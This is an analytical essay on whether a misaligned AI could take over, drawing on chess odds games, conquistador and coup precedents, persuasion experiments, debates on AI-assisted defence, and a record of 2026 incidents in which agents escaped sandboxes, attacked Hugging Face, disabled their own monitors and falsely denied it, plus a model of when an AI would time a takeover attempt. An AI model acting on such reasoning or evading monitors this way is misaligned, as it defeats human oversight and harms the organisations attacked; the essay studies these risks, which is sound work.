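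In November 2025, 17 players with an average rating of 2166 played 31 slow games for prize money against the chess engine Leela, which started without one of its rooks. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Leela ran on a home computer, moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen games at once. In every game Leela lost, the human had an accuracy score of at least 97%. At a faster pace, usually three minutes a side plus two seconds a move, the same version won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top fifty. Without its queen, Leela can match anyone in blitz who is much weaker than an International Master, a title that usually requires a rating of 2400.

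The developers also offered $300 to the first strong player to finish ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, won the prize, by 20 to 14.

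These results are consistent with titotal's general claim, since no engine could win with only a king, but they make it much less reassuring. The handicap that was enough to beat Stockfish depended on how Stockfish chose its moves. When an engine chose them differently, an opponent needed to be more than a thousand rating points stronger, though part of that difference may come from the speed of the games. Someone who had used the 2023 result to decide how large a lead was safe would have chosen one that was far too small.

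Leela's success may not carry over to a takeover for two reasons. First, its versions had played over a million games by December 2025, so the developers could see which changes worked against people, while an AI could not rehearse a takeover in the same way. Second, the humans did much better with more time. Playing without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of about 2909 in blitz but only 2321 in slow games. If conflict with an AI is similar, humans would keep much more of their advantage in resources when they had time to think than when they had to respond at once.

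### What chess leaves out

Chess players can both see the whole board and know they are playing, whereas an AI could hide its resources and might be able to hide that a contest had begun. A reader of titotal's essay, objecting to the idea of catching a rogue AI early, argued that detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence, so the smarter side may never have to fight when it is weakest. Chess also has fixed rules, so players never face a piece they haven't seen before, but an AI might invent a weapon or find a flaw in software that its opponents thought secure.

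A real contest is more like shogi than chess. In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, players can return captured pieces to the board as their own, so a small early success can grow quickly. Real resources can change sides too, since soldiers defect and companies sell to new customers. An AI can also copy itself onto any suitable computer it can reach, and it might take hundreds of actions in the time its opponents need to arrange a meeting.

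titotal agrees that most of these differences favour the more intelligent side. On the other hand, the initial imbalance could be far greater than a queen. The world's armed forces might unite against an AI that still needed people to supply its electricity, and in titotal's example, it is hard to outthink a missile heading for a server farm. People can also bring in resources that were not on the board at the start. An AI with few resources would therefore have to gain them faster than its opponents could organise, and historians know of people who did something similar.

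### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* describes three expeditions from the early sixteenth century, which suggest that an AI might not need almost magical technology to win. It would need such technology if a conqueror had to begin with more power than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo was arguing against that simple model of military takeover, which he describes in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*.

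Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace, then defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. The people of the capital, Tenochtitlán, rose up and drove him out, inflicting heavy losses. He returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and took the city.

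Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca empire in 1532, during a civil war and an epidemic. He invited the emperor to a meeting, ambushed him and ruled through him for months. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque captured a series of ports that controlled trade across the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and sometimes against enemies who had more cannons.

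Kokotajlo attributes these victories partly to better technology and partly to cunning in strategy and diplomacy, which he thinks came from experience. The Portuguese had been seizing African ports for a century, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. He infers that an AI somewhat better than its opponents at planning, persuasion and war might win without any new physical technology. It might do so by advising one human faction that defeats the others and ends up taking the AI's orders.

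The most common objection is that disease made the conquests possible. Smallpox killed an Inca emperor and his chosen heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths set off the civil war he exploited. A commenter argued that a society that loses most of its people also loses its chain of command, which weakens it much more than the death toll alone would account for. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had seized their emperor, that it also struck Cortés's allies, and that it played no part in Afonso's success. Even if nine-tenths of the local population had died, the Spaniards would still have faced enormous odds. He added that such conquests might require a time of chaos, but withdrew this caveat after reading several histories. His reply works fairly well for Mexico, but in Peru the epidemic and the war were already under way when Pizarro arrived, so his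 case shows what a small force can do to a state in crisis.

Another objection is that the technological gap was larger than Kokotajlo allows. One military historian puts the armies of the Americas thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia, because they lacked horses, steel and disciplined blocks of pikemen. Afonso's ships could beat any others in the Indian Ocean. If so, the cases show what a large advantage in weapons can do, but are weaker evidence about an AI that is only somewhat more cunning.

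Cortés relied heavily on local allies, which complicates the story of a few hundred men defeating millions. In the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Spaniards made up about one in a hundred of his own army, or fewer. Most of the fighting was between peoples of Mexico, many of whom hated Aztec rule for their own reasons. This supports Kokotajlo's view that a newcomer can raise an army by exploiting other people's quarrels. But the newcomer needs suitable quarrels and something to offer allies. Cortés could claim to speak for a powerful king across the sea. An AI that had escaped from its developers would have trouble making a similar claim, though one that worked as a trusted adviser might not need to.

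Kokotajlo denies that he simply picked winners. He notes that Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso came from the same small region within a few decades, and that he predicted a third case from the first two before he had heard of Afonso. That was a reasonable check, but he was looking for another success, and finding one doesn't show how often such expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, later led about 300 men into Florida, and four survived. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513. Nobody has compiled a full list of such attempts and their outcomes for this debate, so the conquests show that a small force can win, but not how likely it is to win.

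The conquests were also slower than they look. Pizarro captured the emperor within a day, but Kokotajlo dates complete Spanish dominance of the region to about 1572, forty years later. During that time, the Inca ruler Manco destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, and the conquerors fought a civil war among themselves. An AI in Pizarro's position would have had to rely on the people it was conquering for chips and electricity throughout those decades.

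### Half of coups succeed

Political scientists record failed coups as well as successful ones, so coups have a base rate of success, which the conquests lack. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010 in which soldiers or other members of a state's elite openly and illegally tried to remove its leader. Just under half of these, 227, succeeded, which Powell and Thyne defined as holding power for at least seven days.

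This figure is striking because plotters are usually far outnumbered by forces nominally loyal to the government. They can usually win without defeating the whole army if they convince undecided officers that they will succeed, often by capturing a few people and buildings. An AI might also be able to convince officers that it would win, particularly if they got their information through systems it controlled.

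The success rate of past coups could easily overstate an AI's chances. Coup plotters generally command troops already. They also choose when to act, so the data omit plots that their leaders abandoned or the police stopped beforehand. Many of the attempts took place in states with weak institutions. A coup counts as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days, which is far short of permanent control, and it captures only one government. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. If an AI had an independent 50% chance of taking control of each, it would have a 1 in 512 chance of taking control of all nine.

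The base rate of one half could also be too low. Human plotters betray one another, lose their nerve and fail to coordinate, and copies of one AI might do these things less often. An AI might not need to seize nine governments separately if it could help one of them dominate the rest. The data also come from contests in which neither side was much cleverer than the other. The base rate is therefore a poor estimate of an AI's chances, but it is evidence against the assumption that a small group inside a state almost never wins.

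### Winning people over

Cortés and the successful coup plotters gained most of their strength by recruiting others. Fodor, in his critique of takeover scenarios, doubted that an AI could do this. Leaders such as Napoleon and Genghis Khan won followers through their presence, speeches and record of success. Fodor found it much less clear how something that communicates by text or video could inspire the same loyalty. If the AI used a human as its public face, it would depend on that person to keep the followers loyal. Bribes and threats would give it some influence over people, but governments can freeze its money. Fodor also saw no reason to assume that an AI skilled at solving problems would be socially skilled, since many brilliant people are not.

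Narayanan and Kapoor made a more testable claim in *AI as Normal Technology*. Besides their prediction about forecasting, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They considered the self-interest condition essential. They objected to an earlier evaluation by other researchers, in which an AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity voluntarily.

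Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford have since tested AI against skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

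| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in an online persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. No individual debater's estimated performance was reliably above the AI's average.

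The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims it made per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

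In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with having an unrelated conversation, talking to a canvasser increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking to the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These results are hard to reconcile with Fodor's suggestion that text is a severe handicap. Text suits an AI better than it suits people, at least when both are talking to strangers. People can apparently also become attached to a text-based system, not just persuaded by it. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days.

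The donation test did not measure loyalty under risk. Participants who donated gave at most a pound, which they had just received, to a respected charity, and no one tried to talk them out of it. A helper in a takeover might have to lie to their family for months and stay silent when the police offered a deal. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the earlier test applies to this one too, so their prediction about self-interest remains untested. It is also hard to see how dozens of quick factual claims, which can shift someone's view of a policy, would keep a frightened accomplice from confessing.

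The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on those who replied had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation. An AI that recruited people would presumably keep talking to them, perhaps every day, but nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would maintain or increase the effect.

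The average effect of persuasion may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a recruiter can pick the most willing people. Suppose an AI openly asks a million people for help with something criminal, and one in 10,000 agrees, giving it 100 helpers. If one in 1,000 of the others reports the request, the authorities receive about 1,000 reports, ten for every recruit. Better persuasion would increase the number of recruits without necessarily reducing the number of reports.

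An AI could avoid much of this problem by not asking for loyalty. In *AGI Ruin*, the person who carries out the physical step thinks it is ordinary paid work. Cortés's allies mostly fought for what they saw as their own interests, and a government that gives an AI more authority because its advice is good is also acting in what it sees as its own interest. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about self-interest, an AI might still recruit nearly everyone it needs by offering wages or useful advice. It would need its helpers' loyalty only once they understood what they were helping with.

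### Numbers in place of cleverness

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that an AI with few resources might not need to be cleverer than its opponents, although all these cases assume it would. Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, imagines AI systems with roughly human skills. Training such a system takes an enormous amount of computing power and running it takes much less, so he estimated that whoever trained the first one could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. He writes that if beings with human-like skills were trying to disempower humanity and were about as numerous as people, "we've got a civilization-level problem."

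Like a hostile country of that size, the copies could earn money, carry out research, break into computer systems and recruit human allies. Those allies might buy property and rent servers in their own names so that the authorities saw nothing unusual. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI has more resources to work with, so no single copy would have to outwit the best human generals or invent a technology beyond human understanding.

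But the AI's opponents would control most of the hardware needed to run those copies. Several hundred million copies would need all of the developer's chips, which are in buildings where other people control the power. An AI that had stolen its own weights and was renting computers with stolen money might get one per cent of that capacity, enough for a few million copies, while trying to hide its spending. Copies are also less varied than a human population, so a trick that exposes one may expose them all. And extra copies would do little to speed up experiments and manufacturing.

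The argument is much stronger if people run the copies willingly. Companies would have strong reasons to employ hundreds of millions of cheap, capable workers, and would supply the chips and electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution to keep adoption slow in high-stakes work. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that people have not been that careful so far. In 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update, and its owners briefly took it down. Millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions.

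Looking up facts is very different from running a power station, so this is only modest evidence about high-stakes work. If businesses and governments came to rely on such systems for that work too, the AIs would no longer start with few resources. They would still have to act together against their owners' wishes, which might be difficult for copies doing separate jobs at separate companies, even if they shared the same goals. An escaped AI on rented servers could coordinate its copies more easily, but it could run fewer of them.

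## Detection and resistance by people who also have AI

Barak and Edelman describe a takeover attempt as a contest between an AI with long-term goals and people aided by AI tools that have only short-term goals. They think it is wrong to compare the AI with people who have roughly today's defences, as takeover stories often do.

### Two conditions for losing control

Barak and Edelman call an AI powerful if it far outperforms all of today's humans across many fields. They argue that people can lose control to AI only if two hypotheses are both true:

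1. There will be a powerful AI that has long-term goals.
2. In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

They accept hypothesis 1 for the sake of argument but doubt hypothesis 2. If an AI without long-term goals can be just as good at writing secure software and spotting intruders as an AI with them, a government can use thousands of the former without worrying that they are plotting against it. A misaligned AI would then have to be stronger than people with those tools, which is much harder than being stronger than people today.

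Barak and Edelman's doubts rest partly on how developers train AI. When a system gets its reward only at the end of a long series of actions, most attempts hit a dead end first, and the system learns little from them. If each action had a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, about 37% of attempts would get through 100 actions, but only one in 23,000 would get through 1,000. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train some powerful systems on short tasks. They see no reason why such a system would reliably develop a long-term goal unless that goal helped with the short tasks. People could also check much of its work, because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it.

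A footnote in Barak and Edelman's essay weakens their argument. In the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a chess engine could consistently beat an engine alone. Major tournaments for such teams seem to have died out since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer added anything. If the same happens in security, AI systems will do the defending, and the outcome will depend on whether people can trust those systems. Barak and Edelman could answer that winning a chess game is a short-term goal by their definition, and that people will stay useful for longer in strategy.

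A takeover also seems possible under weaker conditions than those in Hypothesis 2. An AI that planned in secret and chose when to act might win with an advantage in one domain against people who had good tools but had not yet installed them.

### New powers for one side only

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a similar objection to the AI 2027 scenario in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He asks why the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. In the scenario, medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029, yet in 2030 an AI called Consensus-1 infects almost everyone with diseases that spread quietly, and nobody notices in time. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by then, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

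Buterin roughly estimates that, for airborne diseases, cleaner air might reduce transmission fourfold, telling people at once that they are infected might reduce it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system might reduce it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would reduce transmission by a factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity, so dividing by 18 would bring the number down to between 0.7 and 1, and outbreaks would generally die out. But Buterin's full range for the combined reduction is 10 to 20, and at the low end measles would still spread. Multiplying the three numbers also assumes that the measures don't overlap, but someone already in quarantine gains little from clean air at the office.

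Buterin is optimistic about computer security too. An attacker who alone had a superhuman tool for finding software flaws would find many, but developers with the same tool could find them before releasing a program. He admits that many experts are less hopeful. He proposes countering persuasion by giving people AI advisers that run on their own devices and are loyal to them, starting with the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions.

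He does not claim that people would win such a war cleanly. His argument is that if an attack would probably fail at least in part, an AI that already held a powerful position would have good reason not to try it. His defences also depend on three conditions:

- Local authorities that Consensus-1 does not control are in charge of physical security.
- Consensus-1 cannot hack and disable all their defences at once.
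- It does not control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answers that in the race ending, misaligned systems would build the defences. People in that ending never learn how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so nobody has a loyal AI adviser on their phone. He imagines that the leading AI companies absorb or crush their rivals during 2028. New medical devices then come from the systems planning the attack, which sabotage any device that would get in the way. China's leading AI is also misaligned, and American leaders wouldn't trust it anyway.

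Kokotajlo agrees that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could foil any particular attack if it prepared carefully, and he expects real events to be messier than the story, which he and his co-authors had to keep short. But he thinks a six-month lead is probably too much for defenders to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than that. Surviving the first strike isn't enough either. In his example, France could have a power grid that no AI can hack and still lose to an army of robots built in the United States and China.

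Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, thought a six-month gap might not matter much, since new infrastructure takes years to spread. He also doubted that the sabotage would go unnoticed. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defences and ask human experts to make their own list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the AI not to do it again.

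Kokotajlo replied by comparing such an AI to OpenAI. Outside experts could list reforms that would stop the company from gaining too much power, and he doubts that it is carrying out any of the best ten. Most people do not conclude from this that OpenAI is malicious. Similarly, an AI could fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it.

Lukas Finnveden pointed out that this comparison is weaker if everyone at a company wants these defences from their AI, because the AI's position would then be more like that of OpenAI facing pressure from the government and most of society. Kokotajlo agreed that the situation would be different if everyone at the company also distrusted the AI. He had been imagining leaders who trust the AI and a few worried employees. Davidson's test therefore has a reasonable chance of working if a company's leaders are suspicious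 of the AI, but very little chance if they aren't.

### Several AIs that people can trust

Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree about whether there will be several capable AI systems that people can trust and that are independent of the leading one. Most of Buterin's defences are plausible if even one such system is close behind the leader. But if every capable AI is misaligned, better defensive technology helps much less, because the AIs that design it have reason to leave gaps.

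Having many AI companies does not guarantee that any of them will build a trustworthy AI. If five companies each have a 20% chance, and their chances are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. If they all use the same methods and succeed or fail together, the chance is only 20%. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, made this point in reply to Buterin and added that even hundreds of companies would probably train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. People would also have to work out which of the five AIs to trust, and all five might claim to be trustworthy.

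Misaligned AIs with different goals might get in one another's way. Finnveden expects them to work together to overthrow people and then divide what they gain. Davidson asks why none of them would side with humans instead, since one AI could expose the others for a reward, and courts and contracts make people's promises more believable than those of AIs plotting to break the law. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, replies that people could not check or enforce a deal with a superintelligence, which would betray them once it no longer needed them. Finnveden thinks people would probably not offer AIs a large share of all future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover.

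Davidson's idea seems most promising for AIs that are only somewhat smarter than people. An informer could then point to evidence that people can understand for themselves, such as another AI's attempt to copy its own weights. Plotters could choose a plan that leaves no such evidence, but they would have fewer plans to choose from.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a test of hacking ability at OpenAI led to the first large example of AI systems attacking another company without permission. OpenAI gave the test to many agents, AI programs that take actions on their own to complete tasks. It meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a computer sealed off from the internet, but the agents found ways to leave messages for one another and get online. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran commands on 41 of its production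 machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, spent six days at OpenAI investigating why the agents did this. They published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026). Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could get it to accept answers they had obtained by cheating. They had misunderstood the scorer, and the attack did not improve their scores. An employee who helped write Hugging Face's technical report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

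This incident shows how people respond when agents misbehave, though it was not an attempt to take over anything. OpenAI's technical report dates the first message between agents to 12 May. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting online. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the test and the message board, and they decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the system that carried their messages, staff took it offline and removed the agents' access. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had built a new message board.

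OpenAI staff therefore noticed signs of trouble three times before the break-in, but never stopped the agents' activity for good. The company says the managers who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. In the twenty-step plan, $d$ was the chance that a failed step both exposes an AI and ends its attempt. Exposure repeatedly failed to end the agents' activity at OpenAI, so an estimate of $d$ based on how often people notice something odd would be much too high.

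Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to recognise the attack. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company says it found the intrusion with the help of AI that searches security data for suspicious patterns. It then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. OpenAI received an alert about its own network on 19 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned the next day that it was responsible, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

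This is the best real example so far of the people with AI tools that Barak and Edelman describe, and the tools clearly helped. But Hugging Face caught the agents only after the break-in, which had run over a weekend. The commercial models it tried first refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Buterin had warned that hostility to open models could leave defenders without capable AI, and Kokotajlo agreed on that point.

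Barak and Edelman also argued that an AI trained to do well on each task separately would not accept a bad result on one task to gain on later ones. In July, however, some agents deliberately ended their own runs to find out for the others how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) suggests that the agents' habit of cooperating came from earlier training in which agents were allowed to work together. If so, the cooperation was a side effect of training rather than a long-term plan, but agents with short tasks still pursued a shared project for days.

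The attack offers evidence for both sides of the dispute about cooperation. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a different OpenAI model, carried out roughly 5% of the activity, so the attack was not limited to copies of one model. One agent hesitated to attack an outside company, then treated another agent's instruction as permission and went ahead. But some agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop others from moving private data. Others got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. All of these agents came from one company, so the attack doesn't show whether AIs from rival companies would cooperate.

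OpenAI had left its usual protections off during the test to measure what the models could do. It later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it. It also says that its current monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods after studying this attack, so the monitors' success on old records is weaker evidence of how they would handle a new kind of misbehaviour.

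### The rest of the 2026 record

The July attack prompted companies to look for other cases. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations, starting in April (Anadolu Agency). The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and in one case a software project's maintainer rejected malicious code. *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on a health statistics site on 18 June. The Australian government did not learn of it until 10 September. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) mentions another case, in which an agent altered another organisation's database.

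In two cases from October, OpenAI's agents disabled part of their own monitoring. One had earlier been told not to send messages on the company's chat app and took this as a reason to switch off alerts to OpenAI's security team, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The other removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI does not know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to avoid monitoring. Both had considered whether to keep the safeguards, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). These cases are a small example of Kokotajlo's worry about AI weakening the defences it works on, although OpenAI did find out what the agents had done.

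In December, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) described an agent that tried to get cloud credentials from the AI search company Perplexity. Perplexity blocked it, but related attacks succeeded elsewhere. People can deliberately direct an agent to steal, so this may be ordinary crime rather than misalignment.

| Case | What succeeded | What failed or fell short | Who noticed | Delay |
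|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own network, from May | Agents exchanged messages, got online and gained administrator access | Staff shut down the first message board, but agents soon built another | An OpenAI team, then security alerts | Two weeks from the first message to the first sighting, then eight more to a full response |
| Hugging Face, July | Agents took credentials, code and limited private data | No sign of tampering with public models or data, and no gain in test scores | Hugging Face, with AI help | Hugging Face disclosed it 5 days after the break-in began, and OpenAI recognised its agents after 9 |
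| Anthropic's models, from April | Models breached three organisations | — | Anthropic reported it | Three to four months from the earliest case to disclosure |
| UK AI Security Institute's test runs | 19 unsanctioned actions | A maintainer rejected malicious code | The maintainer, in that case | — |
| Medicare statistics site, June | An agent opened non-public files | No patient records turned up | Apparently OpenAI, in a later review | 84 days until the government learned of it |
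| OpenAI training run, September | An agent got online and reached an outside chatbot | OpenAI contained it | OpenAI | Disclosed within days |
| OpenAI's monitoring, October | One agent switched off alerts and another removed its monitor | A false denial did not keep OpenAI from finding out | OpenAI | About two weeks until disclosure |
| Perplexity and two other companies, reported in December | Attackers got cloud credentials from two companies | Perplexity blocked the agent | Perplexity | — |

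Some of these delays are the time before anyone noticed, and others are the time before a company told the people affected. The first kind would matter more to a takeover attempt, although slow disclosure also leaves the next target unprepared. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, has counted 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, and that only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause.

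None of the cases involving OpenAI's, Anthropic's or the institute's agents appears to have been an attempt at takeover. Most arose in training or evaluations, often with normal safeguards switched off, which probably made misbehaviour more common than it would be in ordinary use. The agents in the July attack also rarely tried to deceive people. Some looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, but the only successful falsifications were obvious tests, such as making a command appear to produce a different result. An AI planning a takeover would have much stronger reasons to hide its actions.

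Nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases, because the list omits attempts that nobody noticed and attempts that safeguards stopped without publicity. The number of unnoticed cases may be large. The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that when OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity after July, it informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions. METR had separately documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These searches could find only actions that had left a record.

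### What companies and governments did next

OpenAI stopped using the model behind most of the July attack and locked away copies of it. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It now requires monitors to read the reasoning of its most capable models during all training and tests in which they use tools. Staff are supposed to stop the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm. Under that rule, the alert on 27 June might well have ended the test if the company's systems had rated it serious enough.

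The new measures did not prevent the September case, in which an agent in training used a configuration error to get online. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, this time with no internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had set its own AI agents to look for weaknesses in the remaining connections to the outside world. The agents found flaws in almost every service they examined.

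Buterin recommends this method, and the result supports part of his case, because the company fixed flaws before an attacker used them. But there were still many flaws to find, even after the July attack had put the company on guard. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Its developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February without realising that it was a security risk. A fix protects people only once they install it, and the developers released no new version for months.

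OpenAI's defence also depends on AI agents it built itself. If those agents were misaligned, they could report a hundred flaws and withhold one for their own use, which is what Kokotajlo expects. Outside investigators offer some protection. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

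Governments have mostly relied on voluntary measures. On 16 October, three American agencies published ten recommended practices for handling such incidents, including testing safeguards before relying on them, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report, within 72 hours, any security incident that poses an acute risk to national security. The bill had not become law as of that date, and it would not cover most of the cases in the table.

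OpenAI called the July attack a warning shot, meaning a limited harmful act that alerts people while they can still respond. One of the outside investigators agreed, but wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it "might be the last one we get".

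## When a misaligned AI would act, and why early attempts may fail

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to score well on a test and had no reason to time the break-in carefully. An AI that wanted control of the world would have to decide when to try. If it acts too early, it will probably fail and alert people. If it waits, its developer may discover its aims or replace it with a newer model. How AIs weigh these risks affects whether people will see failed attempts before they face one that could succeed.

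### Strike now or wait

Suppose an AI assigns a value of 1 to a successful takeover, 0 to a failed one and $u$ to leaving things as they are. If its chance of success is $p$, an attempt has an expected value of $p$, so the AI prefers an attempt to leaving things as they are when $p$ exceeds $u$.

Waiting may be better still. Let $q$ be the AI's chance of success at some later date, and let $S$ be the probability that it survives until then. Waiting is worth $Sq$, so the AI acts now only if

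$$p > u \quad \text{and} \quad p > Sq$$

Suppose an AI gets almost nothing from the status quo and could raise its chance of success from 20% to 90% by waiting two years. If it faces a 30% risk of discovery or replacement each year, it survives both years with probability $0.7^2 = 0.49$. Waiting then gives it a $0.49 \times 0.9 \approx 0.44$ chance of success, which is more than 0.20, so it waits. If the yearly risk is 80%, waiting gives it only a $0.04 \times 0.9 \approx 0.04$ chance, so it acts immediately, even though it knows it has only a 20% chance of success. The two choices are equally good at a yearly risk of about 53%.

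An early attempt can be an AI's best option even if it will probably fail. Suppose the AI's chance of success starts at zero and rises by ten percentage points a year. If it also faces a 10% risk each year of being stopped before it acts, it does best to wait about nine years, when an attempt would have a 90% chance of success. If the yearly risk is 30%, it does best to act after three years, with a 30% chance. Including the risk of being stopped first, its overall chance of taking over is about 35% at the lower risk and 10% at the higher one. Closer monitoring raises the yearly risk, so it makes an attempt come sooner but also makes it much more likely to fail.

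### How well AIs judge their own chances

An AI can apply this rule only to its own estimates of $p$, $q$ and $S$, and language models have been bad at estimating their chances of success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, though most could tell to some extent which tasks were harder for them.

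In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it completed the task and lost $1 if it failed. The tasks were ones that the model could do about half the time, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. After repeated failures, all the models still estimated their chances of success at above 50%. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the contracts by the fifth one, and its profits rose. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, so most of their losses came from overestimating their chances.

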